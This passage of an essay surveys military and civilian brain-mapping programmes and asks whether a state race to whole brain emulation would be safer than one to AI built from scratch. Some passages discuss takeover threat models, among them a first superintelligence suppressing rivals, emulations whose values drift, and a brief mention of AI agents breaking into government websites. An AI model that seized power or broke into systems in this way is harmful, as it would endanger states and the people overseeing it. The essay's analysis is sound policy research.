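Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM project, had already listed papers on two earlier chips in a post (Modha 2011). More than 200 people in companies, universities and government laboratories took part in the project. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) wrote that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here". The project's TrueNorth chip is neuromorphic hardware and does not contain a copy of anyone's brain wiring.

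The military connection has continued with a successor chip, NorthPole, which Modha credits partly to a partnership of more than 15 years with DARPA, the Pentagon's research office and the Air Force Research Laboratory. His team described NorthPole in *Science* in 2023, and in 2025 published a paper on a system of 288 NorthPole cards that runs language models. The Next Platform still complained that the public had received little technical detail about the chip, which is the nearest thing to secrecy in the SyNAPSE line of work.

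With NorthPole, IBM also moved further from imitating the brain. Modha told the journal *PNAS* that his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the design. The armed forces got an efficient chip for ordinary AI, and nothing in the published work suggests that they wanted brain emulation.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for a project much closer to emulation. The project, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), aimed to learn from the cortex how to build better AI. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that it began in 2016 as a $100 million effort, though this is not an official figure.

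Researchers first recorded the activity of neurons in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched images. They then cut the same tissue into thousands of slices, imaged the slices with electron microscopes and used software to trace the wiring. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* reports 523 million connections among 200,000 cells. An emulation project needs this kind of data because it shows both how cells connect and what they do in the same animal.

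In 2025 the researchers published ten papers in *Nature* and related journals on the most detailed wiring diagram yet made of any part of a mammal's brain. A US intelligence agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) shared the cost. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, more than 150 scientists worked on the findings for over seven years, and anyone can view the data online, which means that rivals of the United States can too.

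Publishing the map was less generous than it sounds, because if IARPA mainly wanted principles for machine learning, it could still keep any software it later built from them. There is no sign that it did, but we can't tell from the public dataset how IARPA used it. David Markowitz, who had managed the programme at IARPA, told the Allen Institute, one of the laboratories involved, that the achievement "sets the stage for future scaling to the whole brain level".

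### DARPA's share of the BRAIN Initiative

In April 2013 President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to develop better tools for studying the brain. According to AIP's *Administration's BRAIN Initiative* (2013), he planned to request $50 million for the military agency DARPA (45% of the public money), $40 million for NIH and $20 million for the National Science Foundation in the programme's first year.

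DARPA wanted to understand how the brain works as it changes over time and to demonstrate "breakthrough applications" of that knowledge, according to Diálogo Américas' *Better Understanding of Human Brain Supports National Security* (2013). The BRAIN Initiative's funding request for the 2017 fiscal year was about four times its first budget of $110 million, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Obama Administration Proposes Over $434 Million in Funding for the BRAIN Initiative* (2016).

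The initiative's best-known results are public. They include an atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain, based on more than 32 million cells, and the 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain. These results show that the initiative as a whole was fairly open, but because NIH contributed to both, they are weaker evidence about DARPA's part.

### Europe's rule against military research

The European Union tried to keep its own brain research civilian. It launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of its first two "flagship" programmes, according to *Governance of dual-use research in the EU*, a chapter whose author helped write the project's policy on military uses. Research Professional News described the project as a €1 billion initiative.

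The Human Brain Project began with an aim closer to human brain emulation than any of the other programmes. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who first led it, had claimed in 2009 that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. Many neuroscientists protested in 2014 about the project's aims and management, and it moved towards shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain in any detail.

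Because the EU paid for the Human Brain Project, its research had to be non-military. But the project's *SP12, EAB and Ethics Rapporteurs joint workshop on dual use* (2016) acknowledged that armed forces might be interested in the results anyway. In December 2018 the project's ethics group called for stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses of neuroscience. It also said that open science made it difficult to manage applications responsibly, Research Professional News reported.

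The Human Brain Project's civilian rule kept the military from setting the project's goals, but it could not keep the findings out of a later arms race. The rule bound only the scientists who took the project's money, not an army that downloaded their software. The ethics group also pointed out that many universities do civilian and military research side by side. DARPA's public budget describes the military uses the agency had in mind for SyNAPSE, but no public record shows which armies, if any, have used the Human Brain Project's results.

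### China's brain project

China launched its own national project in September 2021, after six years of preparation. Lu's *China Brain Project* reports that the first phase has 59 projects and a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan. The main aim is to explain how the brain produces cognition, but the project also supports work on brain-inspired AI and brain disorders. A *Science* article reproduced in University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022) gave a larger budget of 5 billion yuan ($746 million) under the five-year plan. It put the American initiative's grants up to 2021 at $2.4 billion.

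China's government still publicly invites applications for brain research funding. NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026) relays a March 2026 call for projects that must finish by December 2030. A public call makes it hard for the programme to hide its research topics, though it can still withhold results.

Brain-inspired AI matters here because it might arrive before emulation. *China AI Brain Research*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some of the Chinese scientists involved expect this work to lead to human-level AI one day. CSET found no indication that such a breakthrough was imminent, but it also described American monitoring of Chinese technology as fragmentary and uncoordinated, so the lack of signs is weak evidence. Encouragingly for supporters of a treaty, it found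 that Chinese scientists almost unanimously believe safe AI will require international agreements.

### Small grants for emulation itself

Much less money is meant specifically for emulation. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, includes whole brain emulation among the fields it supports, and offers grants of $10,000 to $100,000, according to *Fund the science and technology of the future*. In 2025 the institute had $4.5 to $5.5 million a year for four areas related to AI, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, and emulation was one topic within one of those areas. Even the full amount would have been about a ninth of DARPA's share of the first BRAIN Initiative request.

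The Foresight Institute gave a seed grant to a project to measure how individual neurons turn inputs into outputs. It justified this as AI safety work because the results could inform strategies for emulation. The institute also worries about concentrated power. Its *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* announced two centres that would offer researchers funding and computing power, partly to keep AI development from becoming too centralised.

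Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of emulation. Neighbouring fields have more money. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly map, to make fast imaging of this kind available across biology.

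Stanford researchers are building a "digital twin" of the human brain with data they will collect over five years. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the result would be a simulation, though headlines can make such projects sound like emulation. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes volunteers watching, listening and describing scenes while scanners record their brain activity from outside the skull. Such scanners can't pick out individual neurons or synapses. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

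### What researchers have mapped and simulated

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the published map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which it called the largest brain map to date. It contains over 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The table adds this to the results that Zanichelli and colleagues collected for other animals:

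| Animal | Wiring mapped by late 2026 | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (300 neurons) | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Basic crawling and sensing in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly (about 150,000) | One female brain; one male brain and nerve cord | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Eye movements and swimming along with a moving scene |
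| Mouse (about 70 million) | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | A cortex of nearly 10 million neurons |
| Human (about 86 billion) | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Networks with a human number of connections, but very simple neurons |

The mouse simulation had 26 billion synapses and ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Its builders combined databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse's brain. Modha described an older, human-scale simulation with 100 trillion synapses, which ran 1,500 times slower than a living brain on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

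No model comes close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call a "minimal brain emulation", which requires a complete and verified wiring diagram, many types of cell, connections that form and disappear, and chemical signals that affect one another. Some of these features are missing from every existing model. Researchers haven't recorded 90% of an animal's individual neurons simultaneously in any species.

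A good map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Scientists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. In 2023, researchers stimulated individual neurons in worms' heads and measured the effects on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. A state with a perfect scan of a human brain would face the same problem with nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

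Computers are further along. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a whole mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. The largest single chips in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so four to seven could hold it. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and AI companies already run far more than that. Moving data between chips would limit the speed, and human neurons probably need more memory each. Still, the hardware for a crude human emulation may exist well before anyone knows what to run on it, and rivals would have the least warning if development happened in that order.

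Scanning is also becoming cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for human checking, and could take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could do the job in about five years for $100 million. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion, which even a superpower would struggle to hide in its budget. If the cost then fell by the same factor as it did between the two mouse estimates, it would drop below $2 billion. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain for $100 million, so these figures for a human brain depend on an optimistic forecast.

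### How much the openness so far can tell us

DARPA and IARPA funded research with an openly military or intelligence purpose, and the scientists still published the main results. No state is publicly known to be trying to emulate a human being.

Any count of these programmes could miss secret ones. DARPA's budget document, for example, is marked "UNCLASSIFIED" on every page, and a secret project would not appear in it. Given the state of the science, it is unlikely that anyone is secretly close to a human emulation, since they would have to be far ahead of everyone else in several fields at once. But a small team could still be reading the public literature, storing scans and waiting.

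Governments also give up little by publishing at this stage. A map of a fly's brain has no obvious military use, and a secret programme would have trouble recruiting academic scientists, because they need to publish to advance their careers. Since 1985, American policy has also left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Early publication is therefore weak evidence that a government will stay open later. For example, a government that will always work in the open might have a 95% chance of publishing its early research, and one that will turn secretive near success might have a 90% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw the government publish, should raise the probability of lasting openness only from 50% to 51%.

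By 1942, American and British physicists had stopped publishing on uranium. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Observers could watch for a similar gap in brain-mapping publications, although a company protecting its trade secrets would also leave one.

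## Would states race more safely to emulation than to AI built from scratch?

Hardly anyone writing between 2009 and 2013 directly compared a race to emulation with a race to AI built from scratch. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about a race to AI, and Eckersley and Sandberg wrote about the dangers of emulation. Salamon compared the two technologies, but her plan assumed a single leader. Dai came closest, arguing that a contest for emulation would be fairer. Together, their judgements suggest that a race to emulation would carry less accident risk but would also give states some new reasons to attack each other.

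### Six factors side by side

The table names whoever made each judgement. The blank cell marks a question that none of them answered.

| Factor | Emulation | De novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | Lower, because people understand a copied human relatively well (Salamon) | High, because haste leaves too little time for safety work (Shulman and Armstrong) |
| Size and use of a lead | A few years could become thousands of subjective years for safety research (Salamon) | A few months could let a state disarm its rivals (Shulman and Armstrong) |
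| Visibility to inspectors | | Poor without very intrusive monitoring (Shulman and Armstrong) |
| Incentive to strike first | Strong if computers are easy to steal (Eckersley and Sandberg) or if an attacker can restore its dead (Shulman) | Strong enough that rivals would sabotage a project seeking sole control (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| Ability to keep agreements | Better, because copies can serve as inspectors (Shulman) | Poor, unless early AI helps to enforce the rules (Shulman and Armstrong) |
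| Effect of openness | Safer if people can secure their computers, perhaps more dangerous if they can't (Eckersley and Sandberg) | Safer, though this is only an intuition (Goertzel and Pitt) |

The clearest difference between the technologies is accident risk, though later writers disputed it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the claim that emulations would be safer because people understand them better and they would inherit human values. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, lists his doubts. An emulation's behavior is harder to predict once someone has modified it, and engineers can deliberately design AI to be easy to understand. Humans often aren't very nice, and copying a person's values might take a more exact copy than producing a useful worker does. In a race, a government could put emulations to work as soon as they were competent,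 before anyone knew whether their values had survived the copying.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that a human emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. An inaccurate copy of a person might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy would find itself in extremely unusual circumstances. In 2011 Salamon was comparing emulations with AI that nobody had built. Developers now have years of experience with trained systems, so the familiarity of a human mind is less of an advantage than it was. But that experience includes AI agents breaking into government websites, so some advantage may remain.

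The judgements about leads differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how the leading state would behave. A state with emulations could also disarm its rivals, and a state far ahead in AI could choose to be careful.

The judgements about agreements apply to different stages, because copied inspectors can't help until the race to build the first emulation is over. Until then, states racing to emulation would need human inspectors, as would states racing to AI.

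The memo's estimates make it clearer what those inspectors could look for, although its author wasn't writing about treaties. To scan a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see its fine structure, a project would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. The chemical preparation would take at least several weeks however much the project spent, but it could finish in three months with roughly four times as many microscopes and staff. A state in a hurry would therefore be easier to spot than a patient one. AI developers in a hurry also need more chips, but they can run them in data centres that already serve other customers.

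Both technologies give states reasons to strike first, but at different times. With AI, the most dangerous moment is probably just before one project succeeds, when rivals have their last chance to sabotage it. In Shulman's war example both sides already have emulations, so the temptation to strike first could last as long as they distrust each other. AI might create a lasting temptation too. A participant in the same reading group's online discussion of *Superintelligence 28* thought that whoever first built a superintelligence would have to use it at once to suppress all competitors, and that several centres of power would almost certainly end up in a cyberwar or worse.

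### Where the proposals work against each other

Salamon wanted fast emulations, and Eckersley and Sandberg wanted slow ones. Which is safer depends on who is likely to lead, because speed increases the effect of the leader's decisions. In an invented example, slow emulations carry a 30% chance of catastrophe under any leader, while fast ones carry a 10% chance under a cautious leader and 50% under a reckless one. Fast emulations are then safer only if the leader is more likely than not to be cautious. Shulman and Armstrong expected a race to favour the less careful, which is a reason to prefer slow emulations if states are racing.

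According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought faster hardware progress was probably bad. It would bring machine intelligence sooner, let people build it with less understanding, and leave less time to respond once it arrived. It would also give small projects a better chance, and he expected those to care less about safety. However, he thought a faster intelligence explosion was more likely to produce a singleton, which would end the competition.

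Slow computers might not be enough to make the change gradual. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes on an earlier chapter of the book, gives a reason to expect a jump. Most technologies improve in small steps because engineers have to design each improvement, but emulation would copy a finished design, the human brain. Similarly, a thief who keeps improving his lock picks gains nothing until the lock opens. If the analogy is right, ten years of steady progress in scanning could have little economic effect, and then a state could suddenly have workers with every human skill.

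The proposals also conflict over information. Open research prevents a secret lead, but it also lets rivals learn how close they are. If a laboratory releases a working mouse emulation, for example, everyone can see how far it has got. In the 2013 race model, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion thought emulation more likely than hand-coded AI to set off a race, for a related reason. Emulations copied from other emulations would know immediately that a race was on, while AI developers could hide most of the later stages from rivals who might make hasty decisions if they knew. Visibility helps if states have already signed a treaty, because they can check whether others are keeping it, but without a treaty it might only lead them to hurry.

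Shulman's superorganisms create another conflict. Copies that are willing to be deleted make good inspectors, but the same willingness could make a government less afraid of war. States might allow such copies on inspection teams but bar them from high office and military command. Inspectors would then have to find out who makes a government's decisions, since a president could sign every order while copies secretly decided what the orders said. A rule that each side keep its archives of saved minds where the other could destroy them in retaliation would restore some deterrence, but a state could easily hide another copy of the files.

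### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Even if states reached emulation safely, they might then race to build AI. Bostrom argued that if emulation came first, a second transition, to AI, might follow. Salamon had also expected emulated researchers to go on to work on AI, but she counted their help as a reason to want emulation first.

Bostrom saw several ways emulations could make the second transition safer. The new AI would enter a world already containing many fast minds, so its arrival should be less explosive. A system would probably be easier to control if those in charge were closer to it in ability. Emulation would also extend the lead of whoever developed it first, and that group might be able to build AI with little interference from others.

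The last benefit depends on having one clear leader. Bostrom noted that emulation might bring a slower transition than AI, and that a slow transition makes it more likely that several powers end up sharing the world. Those powers could then race each other to AI, using emulated researchers to move faster. He thought it unclear whether developing emulation first would lower the total risk.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why. Suppose that building AI first carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 15% risk and the AI that follows it carries 20%. Out of 100 worlds that try emulation first, 15 suffer a catastrophe in the first transition, and 17 of the remaining 85 suffer one in the second. The total risk is 32%, higher than the 30% from building AI first, even though each transition is safer than going straight to AI.

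In general, if r is the risk of going straight to AI, p the risk of the transition to emulation and q the risk of the later transition to AI, the total risk with emulation first is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). This is lower than r only if q is below (r − p)/(1 − p). The table applies the formula to four sets of invented numbers:

| Risk if AI comes first (r) | Risk of emulation (p) | Risk of the later AI (q) | Total with emulation first | Safer order |
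|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 32% | AI first |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | 28% | Emulation first |
| 30% | 25% | 15% | 36% | AI first |
| 60% | 15% | 40% | 49% | Emulation first |

The second and third rows differ only in the risk of emulation. If a race made states careless enough to raise that risk from 15% to 25%, emulation first would become the more dangerous order, unless states got the risk of the later AI below about 7%. Racing to AI would also raise r. So emulation first looks best if only one of its two transitions is a race, for example because the winner of the first has no serious rival in the second.

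The fourth row matches Bostrom's conclusion that there is more reason to promote emulation if one is pessimistic about whether humans can solve the problem of controlling AI. Someone who puts the risk of going straight to AI at 60% could face less total risk by pursuing emulation first, even if the second transition is fairly dangerous. Bostrom also thought the case was stronger for people who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway, and for those who worry less about a second transition or a world with several competing powers.

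### Emulation research might produce neuromorphic AI first

These calculations assume that a state trying to build emulations will succeed. Bostrom doubted this. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that scientists would probably produce a cruder emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, before they could copy someone's beliefs, desires and personality. He expected their work to contribute to neuromorphic AI before they produced even the cruder emulation.

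He thought this spillover was probably bad. Developers might lose the familiar motives of a copied person, as Salamon had warned, and might also end up with a design that nobody had chosen for being easy to understand. In the table's second row, the total risk is 28% if emulation comes first and 30% if AI does. If neuromorphic AI carried a 45% risk, a 13% chance of producing it by mistake would cancel emulation's advantage.

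*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers can't avoid the problem by aiming carefully, because they have to produce partial emulations on the way to whole ones, and these make dangerous capabilities available to people building AI. The essay describes a similar difficulty in AI safety, where researchers who work in the open on early versions of general AI speed up its development, and those who work in isolation probably won't understand enough to make it safe. Applied to emulation, this is an argument against open publication that doesn't depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether thieves could steal the machines, but an AI company wouldn't need to steal anything if it could learn what it needed from a published paper.

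The 2026 memo gives a reason to worry less. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before general AI arrives would bring AI forward by only about a day on average, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. States in an arms race would spend much more. If the effect grew in proportion, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about three months, which is still modest unless the leading AI projects are that close together. The estimate is very rough, and an average can hide a small chance of a very important discovery. It also applies to a time when AI developers already have a successful method. They had more to learn from the brain in 2014, when Bostrom published his book.

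Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the safety of emulation, AI built from scratch, and neuromorphic AI, which he treated as a third route to general AI. The distinction is useful for thinking about races because a government that funds emulation may not be able to choose whether it gets emulation or neuromorphic AI.

### Race dynamics and collaboration in *Superintelligence*

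Bostrom wrote about races to AI in general and did not treat emulation separately. He feared that if several projects were close to success and the first to succeed stood to gain a great deal, all of them would sacrifice safety to improve their chances. He described each team's performance in terms of its capability and a penalty for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28* points out that precautions must also have some benefit, or nobody would take any even without a race. The 2013 model allows for this, since the winner benefits from its own care.

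He hoped that collaboration would make projects safer and slow them down, giving people more time to respond. Projects could also share ideas about safety, and conflict would do less damage. He expected a fairer division of the benefits, and thought this might be easier to negotiate than people assume, because someone who already has a great deal gains little from having more and so loses little by sharing. But he added that this may stop being true if resources can buy extra time and not just more entertainment. This exception seems especially relevant to emulations, because they can always use more computers to run faster or make more copies of themselves. States governed by emulations might therefore find it harder to agree on a division than states with human citizens and powerful AI.

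Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early, when nobody knows who will benefit most from it, but at that stage governments don't yet think the project is important. He suggested starting with a "common good principle", which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One participant in the reading group replied that everyone would support this until somebody gained an advantage. Nobody has a clear advantage in emulation yet, whereas the leading countries and companies in AI already know they are ahead. So an agreement about emulation might be easier to reach today, if someone could persuade any government to spend time on it.

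Bostrom thought that if countries built AI together, the project might need almost impossibly strict security, including near-complete isolation from the outside world. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on the chapter for *Superintelligence 28*, replied that so much secrecy makes sense only if AI improves very quickly near the end, rather than gradually over a long period. Brundage also doubted that the simple race model fits reality well, because customers might reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. Another participant countered that people should concentrate on the cases where incentives don't help.

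A software developer in the discussion doubted that an international team could write good software, arguing that the best programs come from small groups of excellent programmers who know each other well and share an office. The developer suggested that one core team write the AI while outside teams study the code for faults. If an outside team found a fault, the prestige of writing the AI would pass to that team.

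Emulation may suit joint projects better than AI does. Scanning a brain takes thousands of microscopes and a large staff, and laboratories in different countries could each image part of the same brain, as they divided the sequencing in the Human Genome Project. Each partner would hold only some of the data. The arrangement would break down once somebody assembled a complete model, because any partner with a copy could leave and run it alone.

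### The Foresight workshops of 2023 and 2024

Faster progress in AI revived the comparison between emulation and AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire to which the organisers invited thirty researchers. Many people had come to expect general AI sooner, and some wondered whether to speed up emulation so that software with human values would exist in time to make AI less dangerous. The organisers thought this could work only if general AI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and that effort did not create other risks or ethical problems.

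The last condition covers Bostrom's worry about spillover. Foresight Institute noted in its announcement that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would advance AI without helping safety. Participants still disagreed. Some hoped emulations would be easier to align with human values than AI and could help solve the alignment problem, but there was also concern that a better understanding of human thought would speed up AI.

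Views on timing differed widely. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had cut her own estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She also stressed keeping technical insights about emulation confidential, which is nearly the opposite of what Eckersley and Sandberg had recommended. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that people will choose emulation only if it costs no more than general AI.

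Sixty people met in Berkeley the following year. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports their rough estimates for two kinds of emulation. A high-fidelity copy of a human brain, based on its detailed wiring, might take ten years and cost $2 to $4 billion. A low-fidelity version, which uses machine learning to imitate recordings of a person's brain activity and behaviour, might take seven years and cost $1 to $2 billion. The participants didn't all agree on these figures. The group that worked on high-fidelity emulation considered it safer than the low-fidelity kind.

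If they were right about cost and safety, a race could go wrong in a way the early authors hadn't considered. A government in a hurry would be tempted by the cheaper and faster method. If it chose that method, it would have a system trained to behave like a person, with no guarantee that it worked like one inside. Such a system is much closer to ordinary AI than to the emulations Salamon had in mind.

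The participants also noted that even a partly complete emulation might affect the development of general AI, and that research on brain-like AI could produce unsafe systems sooner. In a talk on how emulations' values might drift, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that natural selection could act on emulations, and that people should think about what would lead emulations to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans. Shulman had raised the possibilities of copying and self-sacrifice in 2010. Avramidou emphasized the environment, which she thought people could shape to get better results. An arms race would be a bad environment by this standard, since each rival state would reward emulations for loyalty to its own side.

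Neither workshop's report discusses a race between states. Rao mentions competition among companies, and the Oxfordshire participants feared that AI could support totalitarian regimes, but most of the discussion was about whether emulation could arrive in time to help. The early proposals' questions about treaties and deterrence didn't come up again.

### Is there still a choice in 2026?

The early authors could imagine governments choosing which technology to pursue first, but AI is now so far ahead that this choice has largely disappeared. The 2026 memo's author expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The memo quotes Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay on emulation, as estimating that the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought the date could be wrong by 20 to 50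 years. The Berkeley estimate of ten years looks very optimistic by comparison.

Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but probably not enough for the two to arrive together. According to the memo, even a superintelligent system would have to wait for neurons to grow in the laboratory, test the method on mice and then scan a human brain. These steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and could easily take more than a year. Emulation would then come second, and Bostrom's argument about two transitions would apply in reverse. A world that had survived the arrival of AI would still have to decide who may copy people, though it might have AI to help enforce the decision.

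The memo describes one situation in which emulation could still matter beforehand, a worldwide pause on advanced AI that lasts long enough to develop it. It puts the chance of this at about 1% by multiplying two guesses, a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that politics would permit the pause. It also estimates the benefit of early spending, assuming that the pause has a constant chance of collapsing each month and that emulations take a year to build. Spending $100 million now would make them ready about a third of a month sooner. Even in the most favourable case, when the expected length of the pause equals the time needed to build them, this raises the chance of finishing before the pause collapses by less than 1%.

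But a pause could start a race to emulation. If a treaty stopped states from training more powerful AI but left brain research alone, emulation would become the best remaining way to get large numbers of skilled software workers. Some states might also relabel forbidden AI projects as neuroscience. Negotiators would then have to decide whether to restrict emulation as well, and where ordinary brain research ends and neuromorphic AI begins.
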